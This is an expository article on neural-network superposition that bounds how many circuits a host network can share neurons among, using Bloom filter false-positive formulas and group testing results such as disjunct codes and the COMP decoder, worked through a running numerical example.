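# Group Testing and Bloom Filter Bounds on How Many Circuits a Neural Network Can Superpose

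## What does it mean for circuits to share neurons?

In artificial neural networks, *superposition* means holding or computing more things than there are neurons, by letting several of them share the same neurons. Sharing works only while few of those things are in use at once, and anything that shares a neuron with something else picks up part of its signal. These collisions largely determine how much sharing a network of a given size can tolerate. Statisticians have studied similar collisions since the 1940s in group testing, the theory of pooled blood tests, and computer scientists have studied them since 1970 in a data structure called the Bloom filter.

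### Neurons, features and interference

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 0.3 and 0.5 give a total of −0.2, so the activation is 0, while inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give an activation of 0.7. Schemes for sharing neurons rely heavily on negative biases, which act as thresholds and remove small unwanted inputs completely.

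A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as containing the colour red or being written in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, although it would be tidier for each feature to have its own neuron. This seems to happen in brains too. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the so-called Jennifer Aniston neuron, found in a human brain, also responded to pictures of Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow.

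The same paper explains sharing with colours. Two numbers cannot give red, green and blue an axis each, but they can give each colour a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. A mixed colour is the sum of the three directions, each scaled by the amount of that colour. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red and two thirds each of green and blue). If colours that mix all three are excluded, each point represents only one colour. In the same way, a network can have more features than neurons if its activity is sparse, meaning that far fewer features than neurons are active on any one input.

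Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, quantify the gain from sharing with an example of two features and one stored number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the stored number is the first feature minus the second. A stored +1 means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. A stored 0 normally means that neither is on, but it also results when both are on and cancel. This clash has probability p², or one input in 400 when p = 0.05. Storing only the first feature, and always answering 0 for the second, gives an average squared error of p, or 0.05. Storing the difference gives 2p², or 0.005, because both features are decoded wrongly when they clash.

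The decoder in this example has to be nonlinear, and it uses one ReLU for the positive side and one for the negative side. A *linear readout*, which recovers a value as a fixed weighted sum of neuron activations, explains at most half of either feature's variance here, however rare the features are. *Interference* is the error in one feature or circuit caused by others sharing its neurons, and it matters a lot whether a later step can filter it out.

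Researchers had suspected superposition for some time before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed it in small trained networks. The model in the paper multiplies a list x of feature values by a weight matrix W to get a shorter list, then rebuilds the original as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of biases. In one experiment, x held 20 features of decreasing importance and the shorter list held five numbers. Without the ReLU, the trained model always kept only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were usually nonzero, but it kept more of them as they became rarer, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions (as in the two-feature example) and then in more elaborate shapes. The paper also showed that a network can compute the absolute values of its inputs in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought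 it very unclear how far any of this generalises to real networks.

### Circuits inside a host network

A *circuit* is a small subnetwork that computes one function. A circuit requires more of a network than a feature does, because it has weights as well as activations, and usually several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* models how many circuits could fit in one larger network, the *host*.

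There are T circuits, each d neurons wide in every layer. The host network is D neurons wide, which is less than Td, so some circuits must share neurons. The construction divides each host layer into d *blocks* of N = D/d neurons. It places the first neuron of every circuit in the first block, the second in the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit tend to be active together, and putting them in separate blocks keeps them from using the same host neurons.

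Within its block, each circuit neuron occupies S host neurons, where S is the *redundancy*. All S carry the same value apart from interference, and a linear readout with weights of 1/S recovers that value by averaging them. The construction spreads the circuits about evenly over the neurons and lets no two circuits share more than one neuron in a block. It reshuffles the assignment from one layer to the next so that a circuit does not repeatedly share neurons with the same other circuits. On any one input, at most z circuits are active, with z much smaller than T. The others receive zeros and should stay at zero.

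*Rotations in Superposition* describes an experiment on a slightly modified version of this model, with weights set by hand instead of trained. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle at each layer if an "on-indicator" equals 1. Two of the circuit's four neurons carry the vector and two carry the on-indicator. The experiment's main setting will serve as a running example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
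|---|---|---|
| D | host neurons per layer | 1,000 |
| d | neurons per layer in one circuit | 4 |
| N = D/d | host neurons in a block | 250 |
| T | circuits in the host | 557 |
| S | host neurons per circuit neuron (redundancy) | 6 |
| S/N | connection density | 2.4% |
| z | active circuits on one input | 1 to 3 |

The figure of 557 is the largest number of circuits the experimenters' allocation method could supply for N = 250 and S = 6.

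If each circuit had private neurons, the host would have room for 250 circuits, so sharing lets it hold a little over twice as many. In each block, the 557 circuits occupy six neurons each, which makes 3,342 places on 250 neurons. The load, TS/N, is therefore about 13 circuits per neuron. The arrangement works because nearly all of those circuits are idle. Even with three circuits active, at most 18 of the 250 neurons in a block belong to an active circuit. This fraction, here at most 7.2%, is the *fill*.

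Two given circuits share a neuron in a given block with a probability of roughly one in seven. Six neurons of one circuit and six of the other make 36 pairs, and each pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/250, so the expected number of shared neurons per block is S²/N = 36/250 = 0.144. This is also the probability that they share a neuron, since two circuits never share more than one. *Rotations in Superposition* uses a slightly finer estimate of about 13%. Counting neighbours explains the difference. Each of a circuit's six neurons is shared with about 12.4 other circuits, so the circuit has about 74 neighbours, which is 13% of the 556 other circuits.

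A single collision causes only a small error. Suppose an active circuit has the value 0.8 on its six neurons, and an idle circuit shares one of them. The idle circuit's average should be 0, but it comes out as 0.8/6, or about 0.13. With S = 1, a given pair of circuits would be much less likely to collide (one in 250), but the idle circuit's value would then be the full 0.8. Redundancy makes errors more frequent but smaller, and a threshold can remove small errors.

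### Which circuits are on, what are their values, and can they keep going?

Whether sharing "works" depends on what one wants from the host afterwards.

Sometimes the goal is only to find out which circuits are active. This takes a yes or no for each circuit, and a fair amount of interference is harmless as long as active and inactive circuits stay on opposite sides of a threshold. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this problem for features and call it support recovery. The rebuilt list must be nonzero in the right places, but its exact values don't matter. The typical error is a *false positive*, an inactive circuit that appears active because active circuits cover its neurons.

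Reading a circuit's value is harder than detecting whether it is on. Suppose two active circuits with values 0.8 and 0.5 share one neuron. The shared neuron receives 1.3, so the average over the first circuit's six neurons is (5 × 0.8 + 1.3)/6, or about 0.88. The circuit is still clearly on, but its value is off by about 10%. A threshold can't correct this error, because 0.88 is also a value the circuit could actually have.

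The hardest requirement is that the host keep computing with these values for several layers, because the weights can amplify errors. Suppose a circuit only has to pass on an on-signal of 1, and does so with a single neuron that doubles its input and subtracts 1. A signal of exactly 1 stays at 1, but a signal of 0.99 becomes 0.98 after one layer, 0.96 after two, and 0.36 after six. The rotation circuits therefore use two neurons for the on-indicator. Together, these neurons compute a step that maps anything below 0.25 to 0 and anything above 0.75 to 1, which removes small errors in every layer.

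Noise can also pass from active circuits to idle ones and back. An idle circuit has almost no activations, but its weights remain in the host. When an active circuit leaks into a few dozen idle neighbours, the host applies the neighbours' weights to the leaked signal and can deliver the result to neurons that active circuits use in the next layer. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, this returning noise is the largest source of error in the construction, and it reaches the active circuits only from the second layer on. An experiment with a single layer of computation will therefore miss it.

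So results about storage do not carry over to computation. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of multi-layer circuits grows only as about the square of the width. *Rotations in Superposition* reports that many people expect exponential growth for independent computations too, apparently because of toy models that only store features. According to *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), researchers now have a fairly good grasp of how networks store features in superposition, but know much less about how networks compute with them.

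### Bloom filters, pooled blood and sparse memories

A Bloom filter is a row of bits used to check whether a word belongs to a set without storing the words. All the bits start at 0. Every possible word has a few fixed, random-looking positions in the row, and adding a word to the set changes the bits at its positions to 1. If any of a word's positions holds a 0, the word is certainly absent. If they all hold a 1, the word is probably present, though other words may together have set those bits.

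Circuits share neurons in nearly the same way, with the neurons of a block corresponding to the bits, the T circuits to the possible words, and the active circuits to the added words. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* applies this picture to tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Each token has a sparse set of neurons, and an absent token is mistaken for a present one when the present tokens' sets together cover its whole set. The analogy is closest when the only question is which circuits are active. When two circuits drive the same neuron, it carries the sum of their signals, whereas a bit that two words have set is still 1.

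Pooled blood testing has the same structure. During the Second World War, laboratories mixed several people's blood samples and tested the mixture once. A negative result cleared everyone in the pool, and a positive one meant testing each person separately. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) analysed this method. The designs that resemble shared neurons came later and put each person's blood into several pools at once. In these designs, a pool corresponds to a neuron, a person to a circuit, and a sick person to an active circuit. A healthy person looks sick if every one of their pools also contains blood from someone sick. *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample* points out that the number of tests saved by pooling depends on how rare the disease is. Similarly, the number of neurons saved by sharing depends on how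 few circuits are active.

A sparse-code memory resembles the host network in a different respect, because what it stores causes crowding even when idle. The memory stores pairs of patterns in a grid of connections between two groups of units. Each pattern uses only a few units, and storing a pair switches on the connections between the units of one pattern and the units of the other. When the first pattern appears again, the units that receive a connection from all of its active units switch on. These are the units of its partner, plus an occasional stray unit that other stored pairs happened to connect in the same way. The crowding therefore comes from every pair ever stored, including those nobody is recalling, whereas in a Bloom filter or a blood test it comes from the items present or the people sick at the time. The weights of several hundred idle circuits crowd a host network in much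 the same way as the idle pairs crowd the memory.

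## What false-positive rate does a Bloom filter predict for shared neurons?

Burton Bloom introduced his filter in 1970 using the example of a program that hyphenates words, which *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) recounts. Simple rules hyphenate about nine words in ten correctly, and the rest need a slow table look-up. Bloom suggested keeping the exceptional words in a small filter and looking up only the words that pass it. If an ordinary word passes by accident, the program does one unnecessary look-up but still hyphenates the word correctly.

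### Inserting, querying and the matching parts of a network

Suppose a 12-bit filter assigns each word three positions using hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn a word into random-looking numbers. Inserting "heron", with positions 2, 5 and 9, sets those three bits to 1. Inserting "otter", with positions 5, 7 and 11, sets bits 7 and 11 to 1 and leaves bit 5 at 1.

A query for "badger", with positions 1, 5 and 7, fails because bit 1 is still 0. A query for "stoat", with positions 2, 7 and 11, gives a false positive because "heron" set bit 2 and "otter" set the other two. Insertions never turn a 1 back into a 0, so an inserted word always passes and false negatives cannot happen.

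One block of the host network matches the filter part by part.

| Bloom filter | One block of the host network |
|---|---|
| bits in the row | N neurons |
| positions per word | S neurons per circuit |
| inserted words | z active circuits |
| queries for words nobody inserted | T − z idle circuits |

The comparison treats a neuron as on if at least one active circuit uses it, and off otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can check whether all S neurons of a circuit are on. For S = 6, a ReLU neuron with input weights of 1 and a bias of −5 outputs 1 if all six are on and 0 otherwise.

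Real activations don't match a Bloom filter exactly. Two active circuits could drive a shared neuron in opposite directions and cancel, which would bring back false negatives. The formulas below also leave out the smaller errors from partial coverage.

### From fill to false positives

Suppose each circuit's S neurons are a random choice from the N in the block, independent of the other circuits' choices. An active circuit misses any particular neuron with probability 1 − S/N. All z active circuits miss it with probability (1 − S/N)^z, so the expected fill is

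fill = 1 − (1 − S/N)^z.

An idle circuit is a false positive if every one of its S neurons lies in the filled part. Treating these as S independent draws gives

false-positive rate ≈ [1 − (1 − S/N)^z]^S.

In the running example, with N = 250, S = 6 and three active circuits, the fill is 1 − 0.976³, or about 0.07. Its sixth power is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying by the 554 idle circuits gives an expected 0.00007 false positives per input, or about one in every 15,000 inputs.

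This multiplication is valid even though the idle circuits' chances are linked by being checked against the same filled neurons on a given input. The link has little effect in a large filter. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher note in *Building a Better Bloom Filter* that the filled fraction stays very close to its average, so the fraction of absent items that pass is close to the probability that a single one passes.

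The hand-built network in *Rotations in Superposition* does even better than random choice. No two of its circuits share more than one neuron in a block, so it takes at least six active circuits to cover all six of an idle circuit's neurons. The experiment never has more than three active circuits, which can cover at most three of the six.

With random choice, the false-positive rate climbs steeply as more circuits become active. Ten active circuits fill about 22% of the block, and the expected number of false positives is about 0.06 per input. Twenty active circuits fill 38%, and the expected number rises to nearly two.

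The number of circuits T appears in neither the fill nor the rate. Adding idle circuits only adds more candidates for a false positive.

### The best number of neurons per circuit

Raising S gives an idle circuit more neurons, and so more chances to include one that is off, which would rule the circuit out. But the active circuits also use more neurons, so fewer neurons are off.

Broder and Mitzenmacher find the balance with a short calculation. When S is much smaller than N, the fraction of neurons that are off, (1 − S/N)^z, is close to e^(−zS/N). Call this fraction p. Then S = −(N/z) ln p, and the logarithm of the false-positive rate is

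S ln(1 − p) = −(N/z) · ln p · ln(1 − p).

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves this expression unchanged, which points to p = 1/2, and calculus confirms that the rate is lowest there. Half the neurons are then on, and

S = (N/z) ln 2 ≈ 0.69 N/z.

Each of the S neurons in an idle circuit is independently on with probability one half, and a false positive occurs when all S are on. The false-positive rate is therefore (1/2)^S, or about 0.6185^(N/z).

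For N = 250 and z = 3, the false-positive rate is lowest when S is about 58, almost ten times the six neurons per circuit in the running example. Raising S from six to 58 lowers the rate from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Six neurons per circuit would be the best choice if about 29 circuits were active at once, but the rate would then be about 1/64, and eight or nine idle circuits would appear active on each input.

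The experimenters kept S far below 58 because their error calculations depend on the limit of one shared neuron per block, and their allocation method could not supply a larger S under that limit. Two circuits with 58 random neurons each would share about 13.

A large S also makes active circuits overlap more. At S = 58, the other two active circuits would use about 41% of an active circuit's neurons, compared with about 5% at S = 6. This overlap would distort a readout of the circuit's value, though it wouldn't harm a yes-or-no test.

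The optimum also conflicts with multi-layer computation. It gives each circuit 0.69/z of the block, here 23%, however wide the block is. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each circuit can use only a small fraction of the host's neurons. Linda Linsefors, who co-wrote it, expects the same of basically any construction that computes in superposition over several layers.

### How many circuits the formula allows

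The expected number of falsely active circuits is about T times the rate. Suppose that one false positive per input, on average, is acceptable. With the best S, the largest permitted number of circuits is then

T ≈ 1/0.6185^(N/z) = e^(0.48 N/z),

where 0.48 is (ln 2)². A stricter limit, such as one false positive per thousand inputs, divides this T by a thousand and leaves the exponent alone.

Since N = D/d, the permitted number of circuits T grows exponentially with the width of the host for fixed circuit size d and number of active circuits z. With three active circuits, about 4.3 more neurons per block are enough to double T, or about 17 more neurons in each host layer if circuits are four neurons wide. The running example's block would allow about 2 × 10¹⁷ circuits, and doubling its width would square that number.

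This growth depends on S rising in proportion to N. If S stays at 6, the fill in a wide block is about 6z/N and the false-positive rate is about (6z/N)⁶. The permitted T then grows only as the sixth power of N, which still allows at least eight million circuits at N = 250.

*Rotations in Superposition* reports an experiment that fell far short of such numbers. It was hard to fit even about 2D/d circuits, or 500 at this size, without noise ruining the computation within the first few layers. The allocation rules out false positives from full coverage, so they cannot explain the difficulty. The exponential estimate applies only to identifying which circuits are on.

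### Corrections for small blocks

People often confuse two versions of this formula. The one above, 1 − (1 − S/N)^z, gives the fill for Bloom's own design, in which each word has S different positions. In the version now common in textbooks, S independent hash functions choose the positions, so two of a word's positions may coincide, and the fill is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^(Sz). Burns (2019), in *On Occupancy Moments and Bloom Filter Efficiency*, thinks the confusion probably began with Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth recalled writing the section on Bloom's method in haste in April 1972.

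For independent hash functions, the textbook rate is slightly too low. *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters* (Bose, Guo and colleagues, 2004) shows this with a two-bit filter that has two hash functions and one inserted word. Half the time, both hashes of the inserted word pick the same bit, so only one bit is on and an absent word passes with probability 1/4. Otherwise, both bits are on and every word passes. The true rate is the average of 1/4 and 1, which is 5/8. The textbook formula squares the average fill of 3/4, which gives only 9/16.

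Bose and colleagues proved that the true false-positive rate is higher than the textbook rate at any filter size when S is at least 2, and that the difference becomes negligible in large filters with a small S. The textbook formula is too low because it averages the fill before taking the power, and an unusually full filter produces many more false positives than an unusually empty one saves. Christensen, Roginsky and Jimeno (2010), in *A new analysis of the false positive rate of a Bloom filter*, corrected a sign in Bose and colleagues' exact formula and gave a stable way to compute it. They found that the textbook formula's relative error can be significant for filters of 32 or 64 bits. At N = 250, S = 6 and z = 3, the true rate is only about 2.6% above the textbook figure.

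Circuits follow Bloom's original design, though, because each occupies S different neurons. For this design Burns proved that the error runs the other way, and Bloom's formula gives an upper limit. Suppose the three active circuits fill 18 of the 250 neurons. The first neuron of an idle circuit is on with probability 18/250. If it is on, only 17 filled neurons remain among the other 249, so the next probability is 17/249, then 16/248, and so on. Bloom's formula uses the same probability for all six. According to Burns, an exact formula has existed since 1979:

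rate = Σ (−1)^i · C(S, i) · [C(N − i, S)/C(N, S)]^z, summed over i from 0 to S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It gives about 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the running example, less than half of Bloom's 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

The table applies both formulas to 250 neurons and three active circuits, again with random allocation. The last column uses the exact rate and 554 idle circuits.

| S | Fill | Bloom's formula | Exact rate | Expected false positives per input |
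|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.012 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.017 |
| 6 | 7.0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 14% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 47 | 46% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 58 | 55% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Most of the practical benefit comes from the first few neurons in each circuit. With one neuron per circuit, six or seven idle circuits would appear active on every input. With three, any idle circuit would appear active on fewer than one input in fifty.

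The exact rate is lowest near S = 47, below the usual estimate of 58. Burns noticed the same tendency in small filters generally and conjectured that the true optimum lies between N/2z and 0.69N/z, here between 42 and 58. Using the usual estimate instead of the optimum raises the rate only slightly. In Burns's example of a 64-bit filter holding four items, the usual estimate of 11 positions per item gives a rate of 4.85 × 10⁻⁴, and the best number, 9, gives 4.55 × 10⁻⁴.

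Bloom's formula becomes exact if the block is instead divided into S equal groups of neurons and each circuit takes one random neuron from each group. The groups then fill independently, so multiplying the S probabilities involves no approximation. Broder and Mitzenmacher describe this design for filters and note that it gives slightly more false positives than the usual one, though it can be easier to run in parallel.

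### The fewest neurons that could do the job

Could a cleverer code than Bloom's tell active from idle circuits with far fewer neurons? Broder and Mitzenmacher rule this out, for neurons that are only on or off, by counting patterns. N such neurons have 2^N patterns. If the false-positive rate is ε, each pattern accepts only about a fraction ε of all the circuits, and it can represent only sets of active circuits that lie entirely within that fraction. This covers roughly ε^z of all possible sets of z circuits. At least (1/ε)^z patterns are therefore necessary, which means

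N ≥ z log₂(1/ε).

A Bloom filter with the best S needs about 1.44 z log₂(1/ε) neurons, which is 1/ln 2 times the minimum, or 44% more. At one false positive per input, the best possible code would allow about 2^(N/z) circuits and the Bloom filter about 2^(0.69 N/z), so both counts grow exponentially with width.

Other filters come closer to the minimum. A fingerprint filter stores a short random label for each item in a compact table and looks up a queried item's label there. Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou (2025), in *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal*, proved that this is the best possible design for filters that must allow both insertions and deletions, when the error rate ε is small. It uses log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 bits per item. At an error rate of 1/256, that is about 9.4 bits, compared with 11.5 for a Bloom filter and a minimum of 8 for a set that never changes. The relevant minimum for a host network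 is 8, because it computes new activations for each input and doesn't need to delete anything. But searching a table of labels is more complicated than checking whether S neurons are all on.

The bound z log₂(1/ε) assumes that T is large enough for several idle circuits to pass the filter's test. In the running example, there are only about 29 million ways to choose three active circuits from 557, so 25 on-or-off neurons could in principle give each choice its own pattern and avoid false positives. A Bloom filter with one false positive per thousand inputs would need about 83 neurons, and each circuit would use about 19 of them. The block has 250 neurons, about three times as many as the filter needs.

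## What does group testing guarantee for every set of active circuits?

The false-positive rate of a Bloom filter is an average over the sets of circuits that could be active, but a host network has one fixed assignment of circuits to neurons. If three circuits cover a fourth, the fourth appears active every time those three run together, however small the average rate is. Group testing has separate results for assignments that never produce this error and assignments that rarely do. Ruling the error out completely takes more neurons, by a factor that grows roughly with the number of active circuits.

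### From pooled blood to a fixed assignment

Dorfman's method, which he proposed for finding syphilis among American conscripts, needs two rounds of tests. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett explain in *Group Testing* (2019) that if z of T people are sick, the best pool size is √(T/z) and the two rounds take at most 2√(Tz) tests. For 557 people with three sick, that means about 41 pools of 13 or 14 people and at most about 82 tests.

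Testing in more rounds reduces the number of tests further. After a positive result, the laboratory can test half of the pool. If that half is negative, someone in the other half must be sick, so each test halves the group left to search. Splitting the population into z groups and then halving within each group takes about z log₂(T/z) tests, plus a number proportional to z. No method can do much better, because each of the C(T, z) possible sets of sick people must produce a different pattern of results. This *counting bound*, N ≥ log₂ C(T, z), gives the figure of 25 neurons for three active circuits out of 557.

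The neurons of one layer can't wait for each other's results, so the relevant branch of the theory is non-adaptive testing, in which the tester fixes all the pools in advance. A table of zeros and ones describes such a design. It has a row for each test and a column for each person, with a 1 wherever the person's blood goes into the test. For a host network, the rows are the N neurons of a block, the columns are the T circuits, and each column contains S ones. A neuron is on if at least one active circuit has a 1 in its row, which makes its output the logical OR of the active circuits. (Real neurons add their inputs, which gives a decoder more to work with but also creates new errors.)

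### Disjunct codes

Kautz and Singleton introduced the central idea in 1964. An assignment is *z-disjunct* if no z circuits together cover all the neurons of another circuit. When at most z circuits are active, every idle circuit then has at least one neuron that no active circuit uses. That neuron is off, while an active circuit has all its neurons on. Checking whether all S of a circuit's neurons are on therefore correctly determines whether it is active, for every set of up to z active circuits.

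Nine neurons in a three-by-three grid give a small example.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Nine neurons in a 3×3 grid can hold 12 circuits of three neurons each: the three rows, the three columns and six diagonals that wrap around at the edges, such as 1-5-9 and 2-6-7. Any two circuits share at most one neuron, so two active circuits can cover at most two of a third circuit's three neurons. The code is therefore 2-disjunct. For example, if 1-2-3 and 1-5-9 are active, neurons 4, 6, 7 and 8 are off, and each of the other ten circuits contains at least one of them. The code is not 3-disjunct, because activating all three rows turns on every neuron and makes all 12 circuits look active.

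A weaker condition, z-separability, would be enough to identify the active circuits in principle. It requires that any two different sets of z circuits turn on different sets of neurons. A decoder could then look up the pattern of active neurons in a list of all possible sets, but checking one circuit at a time might no longer work. The weaker condition saves little, because according to Aldridge and colleagues, Chen and Hwang proved that adding at most one neuron makes any 2z-separable assignment z-disjunct.

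### How many neurons does the guarantee take?

A random assignment can be used to prove that disjunct codes of moderate size exist, though the proof doesn't identify a specific one. Suppose each circuit uses each neuron independently with probability p. For any z active circuits and one idle circuit, a given neuron rules out the idle circuit if the idle circuit uses it and none of the active ones do. This has probability p(1 − p)^z, which is largest when p = 1/(z + 1) and is then at least 1/(e(z + 1)), where e ≈ 2.718. The probability that none of the N neurons rules out the idle circuit is therefore at most e^(−N/(e(z+1))).

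There are (z + 1)·C(T, z + 1) ways to pick z active circuits and one idle circuit. If

N > e(z + 1) · ln[(z + 1)·C(T, z + 1)],

the expected number of failures over all these choices is less than 1. Some assignment must then have no failures at all, since otherwise the average would be at least 1. For large T the right-hand side is about e(z + 1)² ln T, so the required number of neurons grows at most as z² log T. For 557 circuits and three active ones, the formula gives 256 neurons, close to the 250 of the running example.

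The square of z is unavoidable, by an argument that needs no probability. Suppose that a circuit in a z-disjunct code uses at most z neurons and shares every one of them. Activating one other user of each neuron would cover the circuit with at most z others, which contradicts the definition. A circuit without a private neuron must therefore use at least z + 1 neurons. Now set one such circuit aside, along with its neurons. The remaining circuits must form a (z − 1)-disjunct code on the remaining neurons, because the circuit set aside could always be one of the z active ones. Some other circuit therefore uses at least z of the remaining neurons, another uses at least z − 1 of what is left after that, and so on. Adding these up gives

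N ≥ (z + 1) + z + … + 1 = (z + 1)(z + 2)/2.

The only exception is when all the remaining circuits at some stage have private neurons. In that case N is at least T, so sharing neurons does not reduce the number needed.

Shangguan and Ge later raised this bound to about 0.864(z + 1)². For 17 active circuits, the bound is 280 neurons, so a block of 250 neurons that holds more than 250 circuits cannot handle every set of 17 active circuits, whatever the assignment. In general, superposition with a full guarantee is possible only if the number of active circuits is below roughly the square root of the block's width.

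The number of circuits matters too, though less. For a fixed z, D'yachkov and Rykov proved in 1982 that N must grow at least in proportion to z² log T / log z. Ruszinkó and Füredi found bounds of the same form that also hold when z grows with T, but more slowly than √T. The best lower bounds are smaller than the N that random assignments need by a factor of about log z.

### Accepting rare failures

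The network needs far fewer neurons if the assignment only has to work for nearly every set of active circuits. The decoder can stay the same. As in a Bloom filter, it counts a circuit as active if all of that circuit's neurons are on. Group testing researchers call this decoder COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit).

For one particular set of active circuits, a random assignment with p = 1/z leaves a given idle circuit covered with probability about e^(−N/(ez)). With nearly T idle circuits, the expected number of false positives is about T·e^(−N/(ez)), which becomes small once N exceeds

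e · z · ln T.

The guarantee for every set takes about (z + 1) times as many neurons as the guarantee for one set. A single neuron is about as likely to rule out an idle circuit in both calculations, but covering every set means preventing more possible failures. One set of active circuits leaves about T idle circuits to rule out, while all sets together leave roughly T^(z+1) combinations of a set and an idle circuit. The number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of this count, which is about z + 1 times as large for all sets.

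The difference is large when many circuits are active. With a million circuits and 100 active, a random assignment with p = 1/z needs about 5,600 neurons to average one false positive per thousand inputs. A guarantee for every set needs at least 8,800 neurons under any assignment, and probably far more.

Whether a neural network needs the strict guarantee depends on its inputs. Aldridge and colleagues describe a view from Gilbert and colleagues that the strict guarantee protects against an opponent who knows the assignment and chooses the active circuits to cause an error. Rare failures are acceptable if inputs activate circuits regardless of which neurons those circuits share, but less acceptable if inputs often activate the few sets that fail.

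Giving every circuit the same number of neurons makes COMP cheaper. With independent random entries, some circuits get unusually few neurons by chance, and other circuits cover them easily. Johnson, Aldridge and Scarlett analysed the more even design in *Performance of group testing algorithms with near-constant tests-per-item* (2016). They draw S = 0.69N/z neurons for each circuit, allowing occasional repeats, and COMP then needs

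N ≈ z ln T / (ln 2)² ≈ 2.08 z ln T.

This is 23.4% less than e·z·ln T. It is also the Bloom filter's formula solved for N, since the two designs are the same. For 557 circuits with three active, the formulas give about 40 neurons for equal numbers and 52 for independent entries, but one false positive per input would still be typical with that many neurons. Both formulas give thresholds for very large T, and the chance of any error tends to zero when N is above them.

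Both designs also require a guess at z, the number of active circuits, which in a network varies from input to input. With independent entries, designing for half the true number requires only about 36% more neurons than designing for the right number, and designing for twice the true number requires about 21% more.

### Better decoders and optimal designs

COMP uses only the neurons that are off. The "definite defectives" decoder also uses the neurons that are on, since each must have at least one active circuit. It first rules out circuits as COMP does, then looks for neurons that are on and have only one remaining candidate. That candidate must be active, and the decoder treats every circuit not identified this way as idle. Aldridge and colleagues report simulations with 500 items and ten defectives in which this decoder came fairly close to the best possible one and COMP did worse. COMP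 is easier to implement in a network, however, because it needs only one ReLU neuron per circuit, while the other decoder needs further computation to compare circuits with one another.

With unlimited computation, the same random design can do as well as any non-adaptive design. Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues completed the proof in *Optimal group testing* (2019). For large T, with z growing as a power of T, the smallest sufficient number of neurons is about the larger of

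z log₂(T/z) and 2.08 z ln z.

The first expression is the counting bound, and it is the larger of the two when z is below about T^0.409, which is about 13 active circuits out of 557. So when few circuits are active, OR neurons with a random assignment can approach the limit for neurons that can compute any function. COMP needs about 44% more neurons than this limit when z is very small compared with T.

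The second expression comes from active circuits that are hidden by other active circuits. A circuit is hidden if the others use all S of its neurons, because the same neurons would then be on even if it were idle. At the best density half the neurons are on, so a given active circuit is hidden with probability about (1/2)^S. For it to be unlikely that any of the z active circuits is hidden, S must exceed log₂ z. Since S = 0.69N/z, N must exceed 2.08 z ln z.

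Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues solved the separate problem of reaching the limit with a fast decoder. They used a modified design based on spatial coupling, a technique from error-correcting codes. Its decoding time grows as a power of T, whereas searching through all sets of z circuits quickly becomes infeasible.

### Circuits that share at most one neuron

In *Rotations in Superposition*, two circuits share at most one neuron per block, so the code is disjunct for up to S − 1 active circuits, or five when S = 6. Barg and Mazumdar give the general version, which goes back to Kautz and Singleton, in *Group testing schemes from codes and designs* (2015). If two circuits share at most λ neurons, the code is disjunct for up to (S − 1)/λ active circuits, rounded down. A guarantee for every set of active circuits depends on the largest overlap between any two circuits. In *Nonadaptive group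 testing with random set of defectives* (2015), Mazumdar shows how the average overlap affects the guarantee when a small fraction of sets may fail.

Counting pairs of neurons gives a limit on the number of circuits. A circuit with S neurons contains S(S − 1)/2 pairs, and no other circuit may contain any of the same pairs. The block has N(N − 1)/2 pairs in total, so

T ≤ N(N − 1) / (S(S − 1)).

For N = 250 and S = 6, this *packing bound* is 62,250/30 = 2,075. Counting the circuits that use each neuron gives a slightly lower bound. Circuits that share a neuron have no other neuron in common, and each uses five of the remaining 249, so at most 49 circuits can use any one neuron. With 250 neurons and six per circuit, there can be at most 2,041 circuits. The three-by-three grid has 12 circuits, which equals its packing bound of 9 × 8 / (3 × 2).

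The experiment has only 557 circuits because of how it chooses their neurons. Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq's allocation method gives each circuit equally spaced neurons, such as 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. For each step size, it fills the block with circuits that share no neurons, which allows at most 41 circuits. Circuits with different steps may share one neuron, but some pairs of steps would make them share several. For example, a circuit starting at 0 with a step of 14 would share neurons 0, 14 and 28 with the circuit above.

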